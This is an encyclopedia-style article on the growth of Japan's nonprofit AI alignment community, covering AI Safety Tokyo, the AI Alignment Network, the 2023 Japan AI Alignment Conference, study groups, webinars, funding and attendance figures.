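# Japan's nonprofit AI alignment groups and the Technical AI Safety conferences in Tokyo

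## How AI alignment came to Japan

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Most alignment research has developed in the United States and Britain. Since 2023, a small group of volunteers, academics and company researchers has been trying to establish the field in Japan, outside government.

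These groups are motivated largely by concern about existential risk, the possibility that a future AI system more capable than people and outside their control could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of their work is field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field rather than doing the research.

In a talk in June 2024, Koichi Takahashi, who leads a research group at the national institute RIKEN, compared two definitions of AI alignment. In a British government report, alignment means that an AI system's goals and behaviour are in line with its developer's values and intentions. The researcher Tan Zhi Xuan defines it as building autonomous systems that robustly act in "our collective interests". A system that faithfully served a malicious developer would meet the British definition but not Tan's. In *Building an AI Safety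 Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) wanted to widen the scope further to include how a whole society of people and AI systems could live in harmony.

Japan's two main alignment organisations are AI Safety Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, started AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023, and the organisation describes a weekly study group on the research literature as its central activity. ALIGN is a nonprofit, chaired by Takahashi, for alignment research, community building and outreach. Rogers's *Announcing TAIS 2024* (Blaine, 2023) invited specialists to the first Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS), in Tokyo in April 2024. The conference returned to Tokyo in 2025 and moved to Oxford in 2026. The government has its own body, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which dates from February 2024 and followed the Hiroshima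 AI Process, the G7's talks on AI governance (J-AISI, 2026). It sits within Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026).

### The scene before 2023

Japan had plenty of discussion about AI and society, which Takahashi traces to meetings that academics began in 2015. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) released its Ethical Guidelines in February 2017. The Ministry of Internal Affairs, with Takahashi among its experts, drafted guidelines for AI research and development the same year. A set of "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" followed in 2019. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes the government as preferring "soft law", meaning guidance in place of binding rules.

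These discussions mostly concerned harms that were already visible: bias, breaches of privacy and copyright, and fake news. Researchers abroad were also worrying about AI systems that nobody could control and about AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks. Takahashi saw "relatively little attention" to such long-term risks in Japan, and only a minor presence of Japanese researchers in alignment. He chaired an organisation that exists to fill this gap, so he had a reason to stress it, but a visitor had formed a similar impression seven years earlier.

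Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spoke at a symposium on AI and society in Tokyo in October 2017. Most people there were not working on the long-term problems of AI. Krakovna (2017), in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, found them curious about these problems but more interested in near-term ethics. She also thought Japanese researchers were more willing than Western ones to talk about human-level AI and consciousness.

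Ryota Kanai, the chief executive of the Tokyo AI company Araya, helped organise the symposium. His report to a Japanese ministry, *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, records 560 visitors over two days. A smaller meeting, Beneficial AI Tokyo, followed on 12 October. Its organisers were Araya, the University of Tokyo's AI centre and two research centres with roots in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, the organisers complained that most initiatives for safe and beneficial AI were Western and mainly Anglophone. Topics for discussion included how to build a community in Japan, technical AI safety and the danger of an arms race. Kanai gives the attendance as 90, while CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) puts it at around 100, more than half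 from Japan and nearby countries.

The participants talked under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, and issued a statement called "Cooperation for Beneficial AI". It urged cooperation over competition and asked developers to align AI with "the values of the communities in which it will be deployed". The next day, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the company GoodAI helped organize a workshop in Araya's office on avoiding a race between AI developers.

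By 2017, a local company had hosted foreign specialists in long-term AI safety in Tokyo, but the city had no regular forum for the subject. Koskinen (2026), in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, dates the country's AI safety gatherings from 2018 and says they became much more regular and structured only after AI Safety Tokyo started. In AI Safety Tokyo's application for retrospective funding, Rogers recalled that, as far as he could tell from "some light research", nobody else in the country wanted to take up the subject when he began. This was an honest exaggeration, since a newcomer could look for the people already interested in the subject and miss them. Takahashi had written a paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Hiroshi Yamakawa* (2017) is an interview with another future director of ALIGN, who already chaired the Whole Brain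 Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit for brain-inspired AI.

### The Japan AI Alignment Conference of March 2023

Araya and the London alignment company Conjecture hosted the Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC 2023) on 11 and 12 March 2023 at a conference centre in Kudanshita, Tokyo. It was the first event in Japan with the word "alignment" in its title. On the event's website, they wrote that safety research in Japan and in the West had "progressed mostly independently of one another" and that they wanted to bridge the divide. In their public announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, they promised to introduce Japanese AI researchers to the problem of controlling AI and Western researchers to a different set of ideas about safety.

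The private hopes were more modest. According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the best case was that the weekend would start a conversation that continued on its own, and the median case was that it would turn up two or three sharp researchers eager to work on alignment directly.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant fund of the effective altruism movement, funded the conference with a $72,827 grant to Conjecture. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application, explained his reasons in the fund's payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*. He knew of very little AI safety outreach in Asia's strong academic communities, and the plan seemed straightforward to him: get talented people who already worked on AI interested in safety and introduce them to people in the field. But he found it hard to judge the Japanese invitation list and had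 concerns about Conjecture. He also could not tell whether the company would have run the conference without the grant, in which case the grant would have freed Conjecture's own money for something less useful. Because of these doubts, he estimated that the grant was about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, but warned that this figure was not especially reliable.

The organisers divided the programme into four half-days:

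- Saturday morning was for common knowledge. The *JAC2023 Agenda* lists a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had also come to Beneficial AI Tokyo, on AI safety in the West and in Japan. An introduction to alignment followed, then an overview of Japanese safety research and discussions in groups of five.
- Saturday afternoon went deeper. The plan had Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, taking questions on the risks. Participants then chose between groups on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), the philosophy of alignment, current applications, and policy and field-building.
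- Sunday morning belonged to the participants. The talks on offer ranged from Richard Ngo on the arguments for misalignment to Yamakawa on "digital sapience" and Kanai on consciousness and intelligence.
- Sunday afternoon was for concrete plans: research proposals, careers, funding and channels for staying in touch.

Sixty-five people took part, 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. Conjecture had aimed for 30 to 40 and had to turn several away. It invited the Western participants, from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Araya invited the Japanese ones, from RIKEN, the University of Tokyo, Keio University and elsewhere. Neither tried to assess participants' competence beforehand, and Conjecture admitted afterwards that some "didn't appear very skilled".

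The Japanese turnout could have been larger. RIKEN was holding an institute-wide event the same weekend. Araya had checked public listings for clashes but learned of this one only a few weeks after the invitations had gone out. Some RIKEN researchers came anyway, and others wrote that they would have liked to. Missing the clash was a serious oversight because the event was meant to reach Japan's senior AI researchers.

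In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. They rated networking the most valuable part. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before, and a majority of respondents expressed urgency and concern. Western participants tended to find the weekend less helpful, and one found it not helpful at all. The 91% deserves little weight, because Conjecture did not say how many people answered and guests tend to be kind when their hosts survey them straight after an event. The split between the two groups is more informative, because the hosts had no reason to invent it. Conjecture thought that participants who already knew the subject had probably not advanced their research ideas. The conference worked as an introduction to alignment, but mostly not as the two-way exchange described in its announcement.

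Everyone spoke English, but some were less comfortable with it than others, and the opening presentation on alignment was too fast and too technical for many of the newcomers. Participants also spent a lot of time discussing how poorly "alignment" translates into Japanese. The translation problem made it harder to understand what a "misaligned" system would be, and some feared it would also make it harder to build a community under that name.

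### The claim about Shinto and Buddhism

Conjecture also thought it had encountered a different worldview. The simple version of its idea is that Japan is more optimistic about technology than the West and expects AI to live harmoniously with people. The more ambitious version is that axioms inspired by Buddhism and Shinto lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will be conscious and aligned by default.

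This is the organisers' hypothesis, and they offered little to support it. They reported that a senior RIKEN researcher had said, "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible." They also observed that Japanese researchers take machine consciousness seriously, whereas few people in the West discuss it. A commenter on the postmortem added examples from popular culture, such as the friendly robots of the Astro Boy comics and Shinto ceremonies to welcome new industrial robots to a factory, and Conjecture was glad of the support.

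None of this is strong evidence that the optimism rests on deep axioms. The RIKEN remark does not mention religion, and its first half is gloomier than much Western opinion. Believing that coexistence is possible is also much weaker than believing it is the default. The interest in machine consciousness is real, and Krakovna noticed something like it in 2017, but Araya chose the Japanese guests and its chief executive, Kanai, works on consciousness himself, so the guests may have been unusually interested in the subject. Comics and factory ceremonies are some evidence of attitudes to robots, but very little evidence of what AI researchers expect from a superintelligence. In Conjecture's own survey, two days of talks left many respondents with a sense of urgency, which would be odd if the optimism rested on deep axioms.

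Some Japanese advocates explain themselves in these terms. One wrote on LessWrong, a web forum for alignment discussion, that his animistic and polytheistic background had led him to ask how people and advanced AI could prosper together. A Tokyo lawyer and founding member of AI Safety Tokyo offered a different account on the same forum, which he called a hunch. He suggested that arguments from a small probability of a very specific catastrophe fail to persuade people in Japan because they are abstract, and that the same concerns would be better received in a concrete setting. Asking Japanese and Western AI researchers the same questions would be a way to test both ideas. Conjecture's survey could not do this because it covered only one conference's guests.

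### What followed

Soon after the conference, Anneke Pogarell and Moon Nagai, two effective altruism organisers, set up a Slack channel called AI Alignment Japan with other participants. It quickly grew to nearly 150 members, more than twice the conference's attendance. Some participants began translating alignment texts into Japanese. Araya hired one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and Conjecture was in talks with two more about projects.

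Conjecture was nonetheless unsure what it had achieved, and described two worlds that would fit the evidence equally well. In "World A", a few bright students and companies were now chatting about alignment, but the conversation might neither grow nor contribute to the field. In "World B", the conversation would grow and produce valuable work. Conjecture thought it should probably not host more such events if World A was the true one. The preparations had taken three months and about half of one employee's time, plus two days from every participant.

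One later development points towards World B. Conjecture told the LTFF that some of the Japanese attendees were thinking of creating an alignment organisation, and Rogers describes ALIGN as having started in the wake of the conference. It is hard to say how much of this the conference caused, because large language models became famous in the same months, and Rogers credits them with making safety a global priority. Other people were also organising alignment events in Japan. In July 2023 the international conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, met in Sapporo with a special session and a workshop on alignment. According to AI Safety Tokyo's *ALIFE 2023*, Simon McGregor, Rory Greig and Chris Buckley ran these independently. They wanted to introduce alignment to artificial-life researchers, and they announced a panel with the Tokyo researcher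 Takashi Ikegami and alignment researchers such as John Wentworth and Jan Kulveit.

### Why Japan?

Takahashi called Japan's weak presence in alignment a missed opportunity because Japan is the only Asian member of the G7, is prominent in international talks on AI governance, and has many researchers, and because those talks need geographical and cultural diversity. Koskinen, a member of AI Safety Tokyo, has since added a financial argument. In an appeal for funds, he estimated that employing an AI safety researcher costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much in the United States as in Japan.

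An obvious objection to a special effort in Japan is that nobody builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, there. A commenter on LessWrong sincerely asked whether enough people in Japan were working on potentially dangerous systems to warrant one. He had not heard of rapid progress towards transformative AI in Japan, and progress seemed to be coming from the United States. Another commenter added that reaching each language and culture takes work, and that few people are available to do it.

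Japan's government would like the country to train leading AI models of its own. Çelebi (2025), in *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI*, reports that the government plans to put roughly 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) over five years into a new company for domestic AI. But the plan is unlikely to succeed even on a favorable view, and Kwaak (2026), in *Japan doubles down on high-risk AI infrastructure bets amid long odds*, still put the United States and China ahead. For now, anyone who wants to influence the engineers who train the most powerful models would do better outside Japan.

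The objection is weaker against Takahashi's argument about researchers. People can study how a model works, or prove theorems about how agents behave, far from the company that trained it, and Parikh's case for the LTFF grant depended only on finding talented people who might change fields. The argument from Japan's G7 seat depends on whether the officials who sit there are interested in long-term risk. Cultural diversity would matter most if Japanese researchers brought ideas that the field lacked. A third commenter on LessWrong had a similar hope, that academics in Japan might be less averse to alignment than those in the West, who might then be more receptive when the ideas came back from abroad.

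## AI Safety Tokyo and its study group

Rogers started AI Safety Tokyo about two months before JAC 2023, without a grant or institutional backing. He had a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and four years' experience as a machine-learning engineer. At Five, a European self-driving-car start-up, he had regularly hosted reading groups on machine learning. He spoke good Japanese, but he thought it mattered more that he lived in Japan and could knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch.

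In early 2024, Rogers explained his aims in AI Safety Tokyo's application for retrospective funding. He wanted to build a safety community in Tokyo from scratch. His highest hope was that the group would become the AI safety hub for Asia, finding talented people and sending them wherever they could do the most good. He paid for the first year himself because visa problems, since resolved, had kept him from seeking funding. Looking back, he thought he had started with perhaps a 50% chance of getting anyone other than his immediate friends to turn up and keep coming.

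AI Safety Tokyo was founded in January 2023, according to its own page and Koskinen's survey of the Japanese scene. But the organisers write on the group's Effective Altruism Forum page that they have met since 2022, and Rogers once placed the March 2023 conference three months after the start, which would mean December 2022. The dates probably differ by only a few weeks. Some people may have begun meeting informally at the end of 2022 and taken the name in January, but this is a guess.

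### How the study group works

Rogers built the group around a benkyōkai, a regular study meeting common in Japan. Each session covers one subject, usually a new paper or a recent policy development. The organisers announce it with a short description and often a question to debate. One person presents the material, and everyone discusses it. Rogers has presented some sessions, and members and visiting researchers, including Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN, have presented others.

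The organisers pitch the discussion at "an interested technical layperson" and assume no knowledge of the field. On AI Safety Tokyo's study-group page, they compare the meetings to seminars for an introductory safety course that universities do not offer yet. Members have backgrounds in computer science, mathematics, physics, law and philosophy. The material can still be demanding. André Röhm, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, presented research that compares a language model with a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states, to test whether the model has learned the structure of a task.

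In May 2025 the group's subject was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and surpass people in most fields by the end of 2027. Harold Godsoe, a technology lawyer, presented it. According to AI Safety Tokyo's announcement, also titled *AI 2027*, he was to explain the scenario and discuss its implications, and members were to consider how likely it was.

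Another session covered a paper from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, on people whose preferences change, which an AI system can itself cause. The organisers' example was Facebook's news feed, which learned that outrageous posts make people outraged and leave them wanting more. Giving these people what they now want serves a preference that the system helped to create, but ignoring their present wishes overrides them. The paper considers eight ways for an AI to respect changing preferences and finds fault with all of them.

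The study group returned to some subjects over several months. In 2024 it discussed sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a language model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. Anthropic had used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and turning this feature up made Claude steer every conversation towards the bridge. The organisers asked whether one could set a model to "be moral" in the same way. Later sessions covered reasons for doubt. One discussed an essay against almost every argument that interpretability research will make AI safer, and another discussed evidence from Anthropic that a feature often fails to activate when the matching concept is present. In April 2025 the group discussed Anthropic's newer method for tracing how Claude reasons.

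The study group met weekly in its first year and monthly by 2025. The change probably came around the middle of 2024. The group discussed Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays *Situational Awareness* in July 2024, a month after their release, and the organisers list ten safety sessions from then until April 2025, or one a month. If the list is complete, the change came before Rogers moved to Britain in late 2024, so the move cannot have caused it. More likely, the group met less often because the organisers had taken on a conference and a second seminar series in spring 2024. The group's mission and members page still called the seminar weekly in November 2025, but this seems to be out of date.

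The meetings are in English, and the organisers refer people who want a study group in Japanese to ALIGN. Using English makes it easy for foreign researchers to join, but must discourage many of the Japanese academics whom the group wants to reach. The same problem appeared at the first TAIS conference, which the group organised with the Tokyo company Noeon Research. AI Safety Tokyo's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* (2024) reports that most attendees lived in Japan, but only 20% were native Japanese speakers.

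### Who came

In the first year, the group held 47 study sessions, with between 4 and 13 people at each and an average of 7. Fifty-two different people came, 21 of them only once. These figures imply about 330 attendances in total, so the other 31 people must have come about ten times each on average.

Attendees came from companies such as Google, Amazon and Rakuten, and from RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and the Shibaura Institute of Technology. Independent safety researchers also dropped in while travelling through Tokyo. The four guest lecturers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Colin Rowat of Rakuten's research institute, and the independent researchers Nicky Pochinkov and Stephen Fowler.

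Rogers added newer figures to AI Safety Tokyo's application in 2025. Another 54 people had come since the first year, bringing the total to just over a hundred. Sixteen of the newcomers (30%) had returned, compared with 60% in the first year. The drop may reflect the monthly schedule, which gives people far fewer chances to come back, rather than less interest in the sessions. Average attendance was still 7, and Rogers counted 13 regular members, defined as people who had attended at least two of the last three seminars.

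The founder wrote these counts for funders, and they do not quite fit together. Adding the 16 returning newcomers to the original 31 gives 47 repeat attendees, but Rogers gives 52. Perhaps five people who had come once in the first year returned later, or perhaps he copied the wrong number, since 52 was also the first year's total attendance. If each of the 13 regulars came to at least two of the last three seminars, those seminars must have averaged almost nine people, more than the seven he reports. They may have been fuller than usual. These discrepancies don't matter much, and Rogers probably wasn't inflating his record, since he claimed an attendance of only seven.

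### Talks and social events

The organisers also tried to reach people who would not come to a seminar. AI Safety Tokyo's forum page mentions social events about once a month. *Conversational AI Safety*, the group's invitation to one in Shibuya, was in Japanese and English. The afternoon was to begin with a short lecture on the Center for AI Safety's public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and on why prominent scientists and company heads had signed it. The rest was to be loosely guided conversation. An earlier afternoon was about GPT-4, with questions such as what people had used it for and how reliable they had found it.

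Rogers gave three outside talks in the first year. At TEDxOtemachi, he told a general audience why large language models could not yet be trusted. He taught the mathematics behind these models to undergraduates at the Shibaura Institute of Technology and touched on safety. He also explained to lawyers at Meritas Asia which uses of generative AI are riskier and how to work around the models' unreliability.

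He also claimed some less measurable results, including making a good impression on Japanese academics, particularly those who study artificial life. By 2025, researchers passing through Tokyo regularly wrote to the group, and its organisers could introduce them to ALIGN or to a laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

### The AI Industry Foundation seminars

In 2024 the group worked with the AI Industry Foundation, which Rogers later called "short-lived", on 14 seminars to help business people prepare for generative AI and benefit from it safely. Rogers gave an overview of Tokyo's AI companies on 23 April, in a session open to in-person and online attendees (AI Safety Tokyo, *AIIF Masterclass*, 2024). Other seminars covered a new government report on AI and copyright, the security of company data, and whether language models' abilities emerge suddenly as the models grow.

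Some seminars had little to do with safety. One introduced a standard notation for drawing diagrams of business processes. The head of a synthetic data company spoke about synthetic data, which is artificial data that stands in for real records. In the last seminar on the group's list, on 9 July, a guest speaker discussed Japan's ambition to become the world's most "AI-friendly" nation.

Rogers estimated that the series had reached another 31 people, though with less technical safety content than the study group offered. Yet 50 people had signed up for the July seminar alone, according to the AI Industry Foundation's *Japan's AI Frontier*. Many of them may not have attended, or Rogers may have left out people the study group had already reached. The seminars were a weak form of alignment outreach, and probably did more to make the organisers known among Tokyo's companies than to interest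 anyone in the control of advanced AI.

### Did anyone change career?

The group's mission is to get people in Japan to work on AI safety, so attendance is only a means. Rogers claimed that in its first year the group had converted at least four mid-career academics and professionals into "HEAs", a term from the Centre for Effective Altruism for highly engaged members of that movement. He described the four without naming them:

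- One was working closely with ALIGN.
- One was looking into a move to safety research.
- One was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI companies.
- One had helped teach a course on AI governance and was starting an organisation through which AI companies could share good safety practice.

Elsewhere in the application, Rogers wrote of "actual career changes", which goes further than his own list. Two of the four people on it were still looking. The other two had clearly put in some effort, but he did not report that anyone had taken a paid job in AI safety. His 2025 update did not mention the four.

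It is also unknown what they would have done without the group. People who spend an evening discussing AI safety are probably already interested in it, and, as with JAC 2023, the sudden fame of language models may explain part of the result. A commenter on the application asked how much of the first year's value was due to Rogers. Rogers first replied that funders should work this out, then credited his own work with all the results he had claimed for the group, including the four conversions. Luis Costigan, the founder of Effective Altruism Japan, supported Rogers but disclosed that they were friends.

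The best evidence for Rogers's influence is a testimonial from a member who said they would not have been "nearly as engaged nor interested in shifting my career" without him. Rogers chose which testimonials to include, but this one addresses the counterfactual directly. The group probably encouraged some curious people. The claim that it caused four career changes is much stronger, and a simple follow-up with the four people would help to settle it.

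Rogers thought AI Safety Tokyo was perhaps unique among local safety groups in reaching mostly mid-career people. The list of members on the group's page gives this some support, though it also includes honoured guests such as Yudkowsky. The 29 people listed are mostly engineers, researchers and company founders, and the page describes only two of them as students.

A student group can direct its members to a doctorate or a first job in AI safety before they settle on another career. Professionals have more skill and could contribute sooner, but they care more about job security and their near-term prospects. Rogers wrote that many of the regulars wanted to work in safety and lacked only good opportunities in Japan. He therefore appealed to professors who could supervise doctoral students, AI companies with Tokyo offices, and Japanese companies that needed help complying with AI rules. Compliance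 work would let members stay in Japan, though it differs from alignment research. Without more jobs, the study group can teach professionals about AI safety but can't help them move into the field.

### After the founder left

Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, which led to what he called a "soft change in leadership". He and Kaitlan Melone of Noeon Research hosted the next Tokyo conference in April 2025, according to AI Safety Tokyo's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*. The study group had depended heavily on him, but it kept meeting monthly through the change.

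By 2026 the group had six board members and almost no budget. Esa Koskinen, a software engineer at Reaktor Japan and a volunteer director of the group, lists its activities as monthly seminars, governance work and conferences. It is unclear exactly what the governance work covers, but the study group has discussed a draft American AI bill and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, and members have attended several events with J-AISI. More organisations were also working on AI safety in Japan by then. Koskinen counts about 80 AI safety events in the country over the past year, across all organisations.

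AI Safety Tokyo calls itself a "special interest group" and does not claim a specific legal form. Its board does not establish its legal status, because informal clubs can have boards too. Koskinen writes that some people in Japan cannot receive foreign grants for legal or practical reasons, and that Japan has had no organization to handle the money for them. Volunteers are preparing the paperwork for a new nonprofit that could do so, which suggests that AI Safety Tokyo is not set up to handle these grants.

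In 2025 Rogers wrote that the group lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, although money could pay for a full-time organiser to run bootcamps and retreats. A year later, Koskinen blamed a lack of funding for the group's failure to expand. In practice these are much the same problem, since a group that cannot pay anyone has to rely on its members' spare time.

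## The AI Alignment Network, and teaching and translation in Japanese

ALIGN does in Japanese much of what AI Safety Tokyo does in English. Its leaders are Japanese academics and company researchers with jobs elsewhere, and several were interested in advanced AI long before ALIGN existed. Takahashi, the chair, works on using AI and robots to do science, and one of his systems found the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. Kanai, whose company co-hosted JAC 2023, is the cofounder.

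The other directors are Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa and Yusuke Hayashi. According to *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile by the Tokyo arts and technology centre CCBT, Hayashi studied quantum entanglement around black holes as a graduate student and then joined the Bank of Japan. At the bank, he was troubled that nobody had a sound account of how people and companies make rational decisions.

Takahashi presented the whole team in June 2024. The later positions below come from Hayashi's *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (2025), Yamakawa's *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* (2026), and a list of advisers to the communications ministry, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2025).

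| Person | Role | Employer in June 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koichi Takahashi | Chair | RIKEN and Keio University | Still ALIGN's representative director in November 2025; directs a RIKEN project on AI models for science |
| Ryota Kanai | Cofounder | Araya (chief executive) | Same in June 2025 |
| Ippei Fujisawa | Director | Araya | Same in June 2025 |
| Hiroshi Yamakawa | Director | University of Tokyo | Same employer in 2026; chairs ALIGN's new Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter |
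| Yusuke Hayashi | Director | Digital Design | Still a director in 2026; chief research officer of Humanity Brain |
| Ryuichi Maruyama | Provisional head of operations | Not given | Still provisional in June 2025 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Outside adviser | Center for AI Safety | Same in June 2025, with David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA listed beside him |

Koskinen counts six board members in 2026 but does not name them. They may be the chair, the cofounder, the three directors and Maruyama, but this is a guess. Yoshinori Okamoto, who wrote a research proposal with Yamakawa and Hayashi, could also be one of the six. Shoka Kadoi, a participant in ALIGN's discussions, describes all three as board members in an English comment on LessWrong. But the comment is a machine translation of his Japanese original, which gives this title only to Yamakawa and Hayashi.

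### When ALIGN began

Takahashi showed a slide in Yokohama on 30 June 2024 that described ALIGN as "established Sep. 2024", although September was still more than two months away. He was speaking at a forum, between the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The programme, OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), confirms the day and already lists ALIGN as one of his affiliations.

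ALIGN was active by then. Rogers had linked its founding to JAC 2023 in AI Safety Tokyo's funding application, which he wrote before the April 2024 conference. By mid-June, ALIGN had reached its fourth webinar.

Takahashi may have been looking ahead to a formal launch. His slides announce a "flagship event" on 9 September 2024 for people from academia, industry and government. Kadoi describes attending a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment, with speakers from all three, which was probably the same event. The date may instead be a typing error for September 2023, which would fit Rogers's account better. The same slides date the Future of Life Institute to 2024, ten years too late.

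ALIGN could have been legally founded in 2023 or 2024. In Japan, a general incorporated association comes into existence when its founders register it, and the ministry's advisory council on AI, AIネットワーク社会推進会議 (2024), listed Takahashi as the representative director of such an association on 6 December 2024. ALIGN had started work by early 2024, probably held its public launch in September 2024, and had registered by that December. A celebration in 2024 does not rule out registration in 2023, because organisations often celebrate late. The government's register of corporations would show the date.

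### Aims

ALIGN aims to do and support research on overcoming risks between AI and humanity. Its community building is meant to bring researchers and practitioners together and connect them with officials, companies and foreign nonprofits. Its outreach includes proposals for how society should change. Rogers described ALIGN in early 2024 as a funding organisation, but Takahashi did not mention grants, and the group never seems to have had much money to give away.

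Takahashi set a target for the next year and a half, which ran to the end of 2025. He wanted to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan. He also drew the subject very broadly, on a map with four areas:

- making today's models serve their developers and users without causing harm
- making a society of people and today's AI systems work well as a whole
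- controlling future systems that are more capable and more autonomous
- making a society of people, ordinary AI and such future systems work well as a whole

Most alignment research elsewhere falls into the first and third areas, which concern individual models. ALIGN's own papers and invited guests are spread across the areas.

Hayashi has since argued for doing this work in a country without a leading AI company. In a talk in June 2025, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would come from San Francisco or from the area between Beijing and Shanghai, and that Japan was not even in the race. But most researchers everywhere are shut out of it, so he expected them to move into newer fields such as safety. He thought they could contribute without knowing how an AGI works inside, and pointed out that OpenAI had asked outside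 researchers to test its o3 model before release and had drawn on work by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute.

These examples support him only in part. All three organisations had paid staff, and OpenAI knew who they were. Hayashi also conceded that only the companies and governments trying to build AGI seriously consider alignment. That is a large obstacle to making it a normal subject in Japan.

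Takahashi had a seat on the ministry's council as ALIGN's representative director, and in November 2025 he sat on its AI governance panel alongside people from Google, Amazon Web Services, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Alignment was therefore represented in policy discussions, but he and Kanai were both on an earlier membership list, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, so the seat probably owes more to Takahashi's own standing than to ALIGN's outreach. In 2026 Koskinen still described AI risks, especially existential ones, as almost unheard of among politicians and the general public. He was asking for money to change this, which gave him a reason to make the situation sound bleak. Even so, if an active organiser in Tokyo saw it that way, it would be hard to say that ALIGN had met its target of making the subject normal.

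### The webinars

ALIGN's most visible activity was a series of at least 14 online talks, mostly by foreign researchers. Between June 2024 and January 2025, the talks took place slightly more than once a month. The guest on 14 June 2024 was Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. He had also helped found a shared office in London for safety researchers. In its invitation, *#4 Dr. Ryan Kidd on the State of AI alignment field building* (2024), ALIGN asked him to include advice for Japan.

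Kidd argued that the field was far too small. He showed an estimate that if making AI safe is as hard as the Apollo programme, it might take around 90,000 scientists and engineers. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected AGI in 2031, and the field was growing by 28% a year. At this rate it would grow between five and six times in seven years, so reaching 90,000 in time would have required a field of about 16,000 people already, and Kidd said it was not close to that size. He did not fully agree with the model behind the estimate, and nobody knows whether the Apollo programme is the right comparison, but his case for training more people does not depend on the exact number.

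MATS had started with five people and had supported 213 by the time of the talk. None of its current scholars came from Japan. Maruyama asked what a new organisation like ALIGN should do if AGI might arrive as early as 2027. Kidd suggested that Japan send MATS more applicants and that someone teach two existing courses in Japanese: AI Safety Fundamentals, an introduction to the subject, and ARENA, a practical course for engineers. He also recommended a physical office for events and visiting researchers. He suggested that J-AISI build coalitions with other countries to slow progress towards AGI.

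Maruyama replied that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment, which was why ALIGN had a role to play. Yamakawa then asked how to explain to the public an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on. Kidd advised him to drop the word "explosion" and talk about a feedback loop, and thought Japanese translations of two long reports on the subject would help.

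David Dalrymple, who gave the eleventh webinar, leads Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme that Hayashi valued at about 11 billion yen. Its researchers are trying to develop mathematical models that people can check, so that anyone deploying a powerful AI system has strong grounds for believing it will be safe. Kidd had named the programme as an example of "provably safe" AI, the kind of slow research that would matter most if AGI took more than another decade. AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #11 with David Dalrymple (davidad)* scheduled half an hour for the talk and 20 minutes for discussion. The talk and slides were in English, but people could ask questions in Japanese, which is sensible for listeners who can follow a technical talk in English but hesitate to speak it.

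Few people signed up at first: 14 for Kidd, 17 for *ALIGN Webinar #1 Dr. Dan Hendrycks on the history of CAIS*, 22 for *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment* and 10 for *ALIGN Webinar #6 Evan Hadfield on AI and Democracy*. Mari Izumikawa, who runs a series called AI Alignment Talk from Japan, co-hosted webinars #2 and #6. More people signed up for later events: 37 for *ALIGN Webinar #9 with Dr. Albert Webson (Google DeepMind)*, 66 for Dalrymple, 34 for *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* (2025) and 61 for *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy*.

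The first four of these average about 16, and the last four about 50. The increase probably reflects real growth in ALIGN's audience, although people who sign up for a free online event often don't attend, and some of the difference may come from the choice of guest. ALIGN also announced that it would not post a recording of Dalrymple's talk, so people had to attend to hear it, whereas they could watch Kidd's talk later on video.

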